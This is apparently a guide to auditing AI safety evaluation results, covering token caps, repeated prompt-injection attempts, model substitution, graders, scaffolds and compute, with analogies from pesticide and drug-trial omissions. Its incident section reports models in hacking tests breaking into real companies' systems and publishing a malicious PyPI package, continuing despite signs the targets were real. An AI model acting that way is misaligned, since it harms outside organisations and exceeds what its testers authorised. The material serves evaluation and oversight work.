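AISI's forecasts show how much a token cap can matter. The institute estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. It also gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizons of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both figures come from runs capped at 2.5 million tokens per task.

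AISI later recalculated horizons with a cap of 50 million. The horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and one recent model's rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend across the past year's models became about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by about 38%. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in the earlier post, would take an expert 12 hours.

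AISI said that the cap understated what the models could do. It kept the cap to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models solved nearly every task and AISI could not calculate a horizon for them. The cap no longer prevents this problem for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks on every run within 2.5 million tokens. AISI disclosed the cap properly, but anyone who quotes "doubling every 4.7 months" without mentioning it hides that setting from readers.

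### Attempts

The earlier example of a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt assumed that the attempts were independent. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This formula often fails badly in tests of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an Anthropic model from November 2025. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula therefore predicts success rates of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63.0%.

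The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding against one target and no chance against another. The average success rate for a single attempt is 25%, so the formula predicts 94% after ten attempts, but the true average can't exceed 50% however many attempts the attacker makes. With any such mixture, the real rate after repeated attempts is lower than the formula predicts. Opus 4.5's results fit a simple mixture closely. If 37% of targets never fell and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, the rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures might fit as well, and in some of them the rate would keep rising after a hundred attempts.

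How testers choose the attacks also matters. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the security firm Gray Swan took them from a competition among thousands of expert attackers and kept those that worked on several models. An attacker who learns from failed attempts, instead of drawing from a fixed set, could succeed more often than the formula predicts. The formula therefore gives neither a safe upper limit nor a reliable estimate, and testers have to measure the success rate at a hundred attempts directly.

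Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports a newer Gray Swan benchmark at one and fifteen attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If OpenAI had published only the single-attempt figure for Sol, and Anthropic only the fifteen-attempt figure for Opus 4.8, a buyer would see 3.1% against 5.5% and choose Sol as the safer model. Yet attacks succeed about six times as often against Sol as against Opus 4.8 with one attempt, and nearly four times as often with fifteen. Anthropic ran this comparison against a competitor, so its results call for caution. However, it tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some, which should have favoured the others. Anthropic's September card for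 Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

Whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios can matter as much as the number of attempts allowed. In another test in the Opus 5 card, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, 7.03% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker broke 23 of the 40 scenarios (57.5%) at least once. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, from a test that allowed 100 attempts per environment. This rate is also the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and should not be read as the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts.

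A safeguard can lower the success rate of a single attempt without lowering the success rate over many attempts. The Opus 4.5 card reports results for the automated attacker against Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating a computer with extended reasoning. Safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the success rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. Those last two percentages are consistent with 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the rise may be due to chance, but the safeguards did not stop a persistent attacker.

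Developers have no common method for these tests. The news site VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in spring 2026 and found that no two matched. Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Comparing Anthropic's 31.5% with 3.7% for OpenAI (1 minus 0.963) would reveal almost nothing about which model is safer, because Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model and worked in a different setting.

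### Elicitation

A model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it, so developers often measure dangerous abilities on a *helpful-only* version, which they have trained less to refuse. Anthropic asked such a version of Opus 5 to run two simulated political influence campaigns on social media, and it earned median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32, while the ordinary version refused. A report on the ordinary version alone would accurately describe what most users can get, but not what someone who got past the refusals could get. Even tests of a helpful-only version may understate what a model can do. Anthropic saw needless refusals in two of the helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.5 that it tested.

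Filters outside the model cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products contain the same model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A test of Fable's hacking ability could therefore partly measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic avoided one form of this mistake when it compared how many of 1,829 known software flaws its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with the safeguards off found 81.3%.

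Tools and instructions can matter as much as the version. A model can't make much use of a 50-million-token budget if its working memory fills up after 200,000, so AISI gave its models the summarising tool that made longer runs possible. Testers also differ over whether to show the model its budget. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* could check how many tokens remained, while those in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of hacking and defence tasks, were not shown their limits. Seeing that tokens are running out might lead a model to rush its answer, but without that information it might still be exploring when the run ends.

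Testers can go further and train the model on practice tasks like those in the test. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could do the same. If a developer releases the weights publicly, a test without such training is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve. The training matters less if people can use the model only through the developer's service and can't train it there.

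### Recognising too little effort

The clearest sign of too small a budget is a score that was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the formula

(score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the slope in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything under 1 as weak growth. If a model solves 40% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 43% within 50 million, the slope is about 10, and the 43% is best read as "at least 43%". A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because a limit on steps or time can stop a model long before it spends its tokens.

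If a report gives no curve, an auditor can ask how the failed runs ended. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. One hit its token limit in 19% of its failed runs and the other in about 81%. A much larger budget hardly raised the second model's success rate, even though so many of its failures came at the limit. It may have been using tokens without making progress. Many failures at the limit are therefore a reason to rerun some tasks with more tokens, to check whether the limit held the model back.

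On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, more tokens would probably have achieved little without a different scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models got no feedback, 92% of runs ended this way and only 8% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs without feedback ran out of tokens, so a higher token limit might still have helped.

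A model may also use less effort than the stated cap allows, since a run can end early. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports both the maximum tokens and the tokens models used, and attributes its success rates to the whole configuration rather than to the model. An auditor who can read transcripts should look for refusals, broken tools and runs that stopped after a few steps. Without transcripts, an auditor can roughly check the cap by comparing it with the time a person would need for the task. For example, if a model fails a hacking task that would take a person 20 hours, and its cap was 2.5 million tokens, the failure is very weak evidence about the model's ability.

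More testing effort can also make a model look more able than it is. *The Capability Frontier* warns that a single run underestimates ability but that the best of several noisy runs overestimates it. Whether twenty attempts are too many depends on how many a real attacker could make. Someone trying to guess a way into a bank's system may get locked out after three, while someone attacking a copy of a program at home can keep trying for hours.

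### One budget or a full curve

A single fixed budget makes models easy to compare, and if many testers use the same one, they can track progress over years. A curve of success against budget allows the same comparison and also shows results for people who can spend less or more. The curve needn't cost more than its most expensive point. *Beyond Success Rate* describes how one run to a high limit also gives the result at every lower limit, if the tester records how much of the budget the model had used when it succeeded. This works best if the model isn't told its budget, because a model that spreads its work over 50 million tokens may do worse in its first 5 million than one told it has only 5 million.

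Testing at high budgets can be very expensive, because AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each further gain of that size therefore needs about twice as much extra budget as the last. AISI proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, a measure from the security firm Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure falls while models get enough tokens to finish, then rises as runs that won't succeed keep using tokens. Its lowest point marks an efficient budget. That budget seems sensible for estimating what an ordinary criminal would spend, but it could badly underestimate a government that wants to break into one particular system and is willing to overpay.

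At current prices, the number of runs is more often the obstacle than the cost of each run. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model at the average cost. Newer models can cost much more. Fable 5.2 has a list price of $8 per million input tokens, so 50 million tokens of new input would cost $400, although cached text would cost less. AISI now keeps its very large budgets for the hardest tasks and is trying to forecast their results from cheaper runs.

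## Checking which AI model was tested and how it was scored

Even a test that allows plenty of effort can mislead if the testers ran a different model from the released one, or if their software altered the questions or misread the answers. An auditor needs to check the model's identity, the form of the questions, the grader and the computers that ran the test.

### Identity of the model

A product name can cover several versions of a model. Developers save copies, called *checkpoints*, during training, and they may test an early one because the final one isn't ready. An early checkpoint may lack some of the released model's skills or some of its safety training, so its results can understate or overstate the released model's risks. Besides helpful-only versions, developers sometimes make a special variant for a public leaderboard.

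The easiest evidence to get is the model identifier that the testers' software sent with each request. Some identifiers are aliases, which mean little without a date because the company can point them at a newer model at any time. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks and reached one of them through the alias "mistral-large-latest". Even an exact identifier shows only which model the testers requested. In the same study, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 2,000 requests recorded under Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras excluded those answers, which left no results for Gemini on one benchmark. An auditor should therefore ask which model the service reported using, as well as which one the testers requested.

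A *hash* is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If a developer records hashes of the weights it tested and the weights it released, matching hashes show that the two files are identical. But the hash doesn't cover the safeguards or the instructions around the model, and it can't prove which file the server loaded. Outsiders can compute hashes only for models with public weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests running models inside secure hardware that could prove which one produced an answer, but this works only if the provider adopts it.

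### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Testers who reach a model through another company's service risk testing the wrong one, because that company can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and 187 research papers that had used them. They examined 24 model offerings from three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some harmfulness scores were below the official figure, and others were nearly double it. A safety researcher who used these services could therefore have wrongly concluded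 that the official model was safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that a service may switch models after passing the test.

The simplest identity checks are weak. A provider can add a hidden instruction that makes a model give a false name, and Cai and colleagues found that models asked for their own size or numerical precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that distinguished different models' writing with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish a model from its *quantised* version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the model it claims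 to offer.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive test for the case where a provider swaps the model on only some requests. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts, runs a genuine copy of the claimed model, and calculates how improbable each answer is under it:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

For each token, *s* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model assigns to it, and *H* and σ² are the expected value and variance of *s* at that point. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for this shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3 and compares the count with a limit set from honest variations.

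The method in *API-TAIL* raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 services classed as honest. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. In the other three trials, the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one of these, the method never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence against the use of an earlier version of the same model, which is the substitution a safety auditor would most suspect. *API-TAIL* reports that an older method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), did worse, but the newer method's developers ran that comparison themselves.

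The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules the method out for most leading commercial models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes examining the summaries of reasoning that such services display, since outsiders often see little else. None of these methods can directly identify a checkpoint that a developer tested in private before release. An auditor trying to identify one needs the developer's records, or at least the checkpoint's stored outputs, to compare with the released model's answers to the same questions.

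### Question format

Gringras also measured how much a safety score depends on whether the model picks from a list of answers or writes its own. Five models answered 220 questions in both forms, for 4,400 answers in all. The first three rows below show the share of safe answers, and the last two show the share of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference, in points |
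|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model looked best. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Claude Opus 4.6, by 57% to 42%. In open-ended form, Opus led by 75% to 60%, so a company could truthfully advertise either result.

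Some of these gaps may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between whole test procedures and does not claim that the models became safer. Either way, a safety score is hard to interpret without knowing the test format, and auditors shouldn't rank scores from different formats together.

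### Scaffold

In the main experiment, Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers from six models. The four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether models refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. When the models answered directly, 75.9% of their answers were safe. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. Each changed this rate by less than a percentage point. The third, called *map-reduce*, lowered it by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

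In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call. Gringras found the list of possible answers in 75 of 150 inputs at the splitting stage but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the calls that answered the parts. The final call received the whole question again, along with several answers written without the options.

Gringras tested how much this mattered by restoring the options for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. The same repair recovered 40% to 66% of the loss for GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, but none for Llama 4. The missing options therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the fall on these questions. The repair also told the model to consider the options, which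 may have helped by itself.

Under map-reduce, the average on the sycophancy questions moved by only 0.4 points, but some models changed much more. Opus resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same items. One possible reason is that Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about twice as often as Llama 4 did, but Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

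An auditor needs to know a scaffold's instructions as well as its general type, because the instructions can also affect results. In a further experiment, several scaffolds made the same four calls but differed in how insistently they told the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by no more than 4 points in any model. The most aggressive version lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, and models more often replied that a passage didn't contain the answer when it did. An auditor should ask for the full text of these instructions and a sample of what each call received.

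Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software for this study and was also one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points, so the main finding still holds. The benchmarks don't cover hacking or weapons, and formats and scaffolds may shift scores in those areas by different amounts.

### Grader

The choice of grader can create a finding even when the model's answers stay the same. For the refusal benchmark, Gringras compared a program that searched for refusal phrases with a judge, the AI model Gemini 3 Flash. The phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. It flagged 39.3% of the calls inside a scaffold as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. It also scored DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests as 14.2 points softer, while the judge's scores moved 3.6 points in the opposite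 direction. The two methods roughly agreed on the fifth finding, that needless refusals fell under map-reduce, by 15.3 points with phrase matching and 13.7 with the judge. Phrase matching works badly here because a model in a scaffold writes a lot of reasoning, which the program can misclassify as partial compliance.

The raw percentage of agreement between two graders can be flattering. If 90% of answers are safe, a grader that calls everything safe is right 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

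κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between graders and is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was only 0.35 between the keyword program and the judge, but 0.86 between that judge and a second one, Opus. GPT-5.2 reached only 0.49 on a small sample, weighted towards long answers, from the same benchmark. Agreement between models is limited evidence that the scores are right, since the models may share a mistake, and the study did not have people re-score the answers blind.

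*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten national and EU members, recommends checking a model judge against human labels on a representative sample. It matters which errors the check counts, because a judge can agree with people on most answers and still understate the difference between two models. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 60% of the unsafe answers but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It flags 30 + 19 = 49 answers, so its total is off by only one, and it agrees with people 96% of the time. If another model gives 200 unsafe answers out of 1,000, the same judge flags 120 + 16 = 136. The second model's true rate is four times the first's, but its reported rate is less than three times as high.

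Auditors should measure the judge's errors separately on safe and unsafe answers, for each model and scaffold. They should decide whether each answer is safe without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. A random sample of 100 answers from the first model would contain only about five unsafe ones, so auditors need to read extra answers that the judge flagged and correct their estimates for the oversampling. They also need a large sample of the answers the judge passed, because these include the unsafe answers it missed.

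Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but they can still produce wrong scores. One of Gringras's scoring programs looked for a single capital letter and treated the word "I" in "I can determine that" as the model's choice. This error produced a 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds, which shrank to 15 points after the correction. Another program left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the scaffolds appeared to make models much more biased. Llama 4 often named several options while reasoning, and counting the last one instead of the first raised its score on bias questions from 77% to 93%.

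The scoring of unreadable answers also affects the results. Under map-reduce, Opus lost 14.7 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and 10.7 when Gringras left them out. Gringras found the two programming errors by reading the raw prompts and answers, and an auditor with little time should probably start by reading those.

### Computing resources

Coding and hacking tests give the model a computer to work on, and the computer's memory and processing power can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares the same Claude model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended amounts, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points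 higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a larger difference than the gap between many neighbouring models on leaderboards.

Extra resources mainly prevented crashes, up to three times the recommended amounts. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a lot of software. With a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while models that write the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

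The effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, whose programming problems are less demanding, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends that testers report the resources they guarantee to each run and the level of use at which the system stops the run. It also recommends that readers distrust leads of under 3 points until they know the setups match. Like a small token budget, a tight memory limit can hide dangerous abilities, so an auditor should ask how many runs the system stopped for using too much memory.

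### Hacking tests connected to the internet by mistake

A mistaken setting can also make it unclear what a test measured. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several models had attacked real organisations during capture-the-flag tests built by the security firm Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the companies, and neither knew.

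Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which models being tested affected real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address, and in four runs it broke into the real company's systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

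The open connection spoiled these runs as measurements of hacking ability. When a model spent hours attacking the wrong company, the run gave little evidence of whether it could have broken into the practice one, and a successful attack might have depended on an outside route the testers never meant to offer. The runs became accidental tests of the models' conduct, but these were also hard to interpret because the testers had given the models false information about where they were.

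In its July report, Anthropic mainly blamed the setup. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models' belief that the targets were simulated was arguably reasonable. Anthropic withdrew that reading in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

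Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly said so about only 1%. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then mentioned the possibility more often but was about as likely to carry on. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly.

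In July, Anthropic cautiously noted that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped by itself, which fitted the idea that more advanced models behave better. When researchers later replayed that run, the model kept attacking most of the time, so it may originally have stopped by luck. The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6.

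The September reading is better supported, although the replays have limits. They began partway through runs in which the model was already misbehaving, and the researchers had to simulate replies from the outside world. The false prompt probably still contributed, since Opus 4.7, for example, attacked much less often in replays that included clues that it had no authorisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this from an incident at AISI, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In that case an auditor would ask whether the testers had set adequate limits and watched the model.

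Until the error was discovered, an honest report on Irregular's tests would have wrongly said that the models had no internet access, and the prompts would have seemed to confirm it. Exposing the error required checking the machines themselves, for example by trying to reach an outside address before the test or reading the network logs afterwards. An auditor therefore needs evidence for each setting as well as the testers' description of it.

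### Configuration record

The auditor fills in one copy of this record for each reported result, since tests in the same system card may use different settings. If the report doesn't give a setting, the auditor should enter "not disclosed". If the only evidence for an entry is the testers' word, the auditor should mark it "unconfirmed".

| Setting | Evidence to ask for | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Test name, version and dates of the runs | Run logs and code version | |
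| Model identifier and checkpoint; ordinary, helpful-only or special variant | Model name returned by the service; hash of the weights | |
| Differences from the released model, including later training and quantisation | Hashes of both sets of weights; training records | |
| Company that ran the model | Request logs; comparison with the developer's own scores | |
| Safeguards and standing instructions | List of active filters; full text of the instructions | |
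| Randomness and reasoning settings | Settings saved with each run | |
| Token budget, counting rule and number of attempts | Usage logs; how the failed runs ended | |
| Question format | Several complete prompts as the model received them | |
| Scaffold, tools and internal instructions | Code; sample inputs to every call | |
| Grader, with its version and instructions | Grader's logs; raw answers beside their scores | |
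| Grader's error rates on safe and unsafe answers | Blind human labels for each model and scaffold | |
| Treatment of empty, unreadable and refused answers | Number of each, and the score with and without them | |
| Memory, processors and time, both guaranteed and maximum | Number of runs stopped at a limit | |
| Systems the model could reach, and what the prompt said about them | Connection test before the run; network logs | |

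## Finding studies and results that were left out

A report can give every setting of the tests it describes and still mislead readers by omitting other tests or some of the events within a test. To find such omissions, an auditor usually needs a second record that should match the report, such as another regulator's file or a public log of test runs. Without a second record, a large collection of results may still show statistical signs that some are missing.

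### Comparing two regulators' files

Pesticide companies often apply for approval in both the United States and the European Union, so an auditor can compare the two regulators' files. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) describes a 2001 study in which a salt of the weedkiller glyphosate affected how much young rats moved. The manufacturer, Syngenta, had sponsored the study. The EPA had a copy, but the EU authorities did not.

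The same two researchers, Mie and Rudén, then looked for other cases. Their 2023 paper, *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, covers only *developmental neurotoxicity* studies, which test whether a chemical disturbs the growing brain. Laboratory staff dose rats during pregnancy and nursing, then measure the offspring's brains and test their movement, startle reflex, learning and memory.

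Mie and Rudén used four published collections and a few other sources to find studies that EPA had received. They kept full studies that tested an active ingredient under an official guideline. They excluded pilot studies, as well as any pesticide that had no farm use, had never been submitted for EU-wide approval, or had an EU application that was not public. If a laboratory had repeated a study soon afterwards, they counted the two as one. This left 35 studies. They checked for each study in the latest EU *dossier*, the file of evidence that companies submit when they apply for approval or renewal. If the study wasn't there, they searched the authorities' assessment reports and peer-review records to find out when the authorities had learned of it.

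Nine of the 35 studies (26%) were missing from the dossiers, and Mie and Rudén found no justification for any of the omissions.

| Pesticide | Sponsor | Study report | Dossier without it | EU authorities learned of it | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta | 2005 | 2016 | 2016–2018 | Lower safety limits |
| Buprofezin | Unknown | about 2002 | 2020 | 2022 | Unknown |
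| Ethoprophos | Bayer | 2004 | 2016 | 2017 | Contributed to loss of approval |
| Fenamidone | Bayer | 2005 | 2013 | 2022 | Possible |
| Fenamiphos | Bayer | 2004 | 2016 | 2018 | None |
| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha | 2005 | 2016 | by 2021 | Possible |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta | 2001 | 2020 | 2022 | Possible |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta | 2003 | 2012 | about 2017 | Stricter hazard label |
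| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical | 2007 | 2020 | 2022 | Possible |

For most of these pesticides, the authorities went without the study's findings for 11 to 21 years after the study report. In five cases they learned of the study from Mie and Rudén. The dossiers that lacked the studies had been on file for no more than about nine years when the authorities found out. Ethoprophos is an awkward case because Mie and Rudén themselves say that EU evaluators had discussed the same study in 2005. The EU evaluators reported no behavioural effects, while EPA's reviewers found effects at every dose.

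The missing studies affected regulatory decisions in at least three cases. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, based new limits for abamectin on delayed sexual development in the rats, which may end some uses, such as on apples. Effects on the rats' offspring also contributed to the EU's refusal to renew its approval of ethoprophos and to a warning label for pymetrozine.

A laboratory's own summary would not always have revealed these effects. In six of the nine cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's NOAEL for the offspring with a regulator's, and the regulator's was lower in four. In July 2026 they released a re-analysis of the fluazinam study. Stockholm University's *Scientists warn* (2026) reports that they found six instances of false statistical reporting by the laboratory, which together obscured harm to the developing brain.

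### The companies' replies

Bayer wrote in its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* that it had always complied with EU rules and that the studies would not have changed the assessments. It had sold ethoprophos and fenamiphos to AMVAC in 2010 and said it had handed over all the studies. Syngenta told the news agency AFP, in *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (2023), that it had complied with all EU data requests and had produced its studies to meet American requirements. Its representative said at a European Parliament hearing in July 2023 that the law requires only relevant data, according to Kottmayer's *ENVI holds hearing on disclosing pesticide toxicity*.

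Bayer's claim about the effect on assessments holds for fenamiphos, because EFSA later read the study and changed nothing, but it doesn't hold for ethoprophos. The sale to AMVAC makes it harder to assign blame, because AMVAC submitted the dossiers that lacked both studies. Mie and Rudén could not tell whether a sponsor had failed to inform an applicant or an applicant had left out a study it knew about. But AMVAC's ethoprophos dossier summarised the seven other reproductive and developmental studies behind the earlier approval, so not all of the information was lost in the sale.

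The companies' legal argument is weaker. *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023), from Germany's federal risk assessment institute (BfR), confirms that the EU does not routinely require this type of study. However, the rules that Mie and Rudén quote have long required applicants to include a full report of the studies they conducted or justify leaving one out. The European Commission concluded that Bayer and Syngenta had breached their obligations, according to Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection*. Mie and Rudén knew of no pesticide company that had paid a penalty for such an omission in the EU. By contrast, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to withholding a diabetes drug's safety data from the FDA and accepted a fine of about $243 million.

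BfR already checks the reports of EPA and other foreign agencies for studies that the EU lacks, and EFSA's director told the hearing that he would welcome automated data exchange with the United States. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of new studies before or as they begin. The rule doesn't cover older studies, which will make up most of the evidence for years because companies rarely repeat them when they renew an approval.

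AI auditors seldom have a second source to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that, for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

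### Comparing cut-off dates

A study can leave out harmful events by stopping its count too early. In the VIGOR trial, the drug company Merck compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Claire Bombardier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems. They also reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, which corresponds to 17 people and 4 people. Three more people on Vioxx had heart attacks after the count stopped, and the article did not include them.

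The trial stopped counting heart attacks a month before it stopped counting stomach and bowel problems, and the article did not mention the difference. The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005 and reaffirmed it in March 2006. They wrote that Merck had chosen the earlier date shortly before the trial ended and had not told them or the academic authors. The authors defended the article, saying that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off fixed in advance and that including them would not have changed the conclusions.

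The defence has some merit, because an analyst who adds late events only after seeing them can also bias a result, and the three extra cases raise the ratio of heart attacks only from about 4:1 to 5:1. But the article also reassured readers that the difference was not significant among patients with no strong medical reason to take aspirin, who made up 96% of the total. In that group, the extra cases change the count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. If the two drugs were equally risky, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur 27% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur 8% of the time. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level, but the second is much less reassuring.

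The fixed date also doesn't explain why the trial counted its main benefit for a month longer than its main harm. Counting a harm for less time than a benefit makes the harm look smaller by comparison, even if the shorter period applies equally to both groups of patients, and it can miss harms that take time to develop. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

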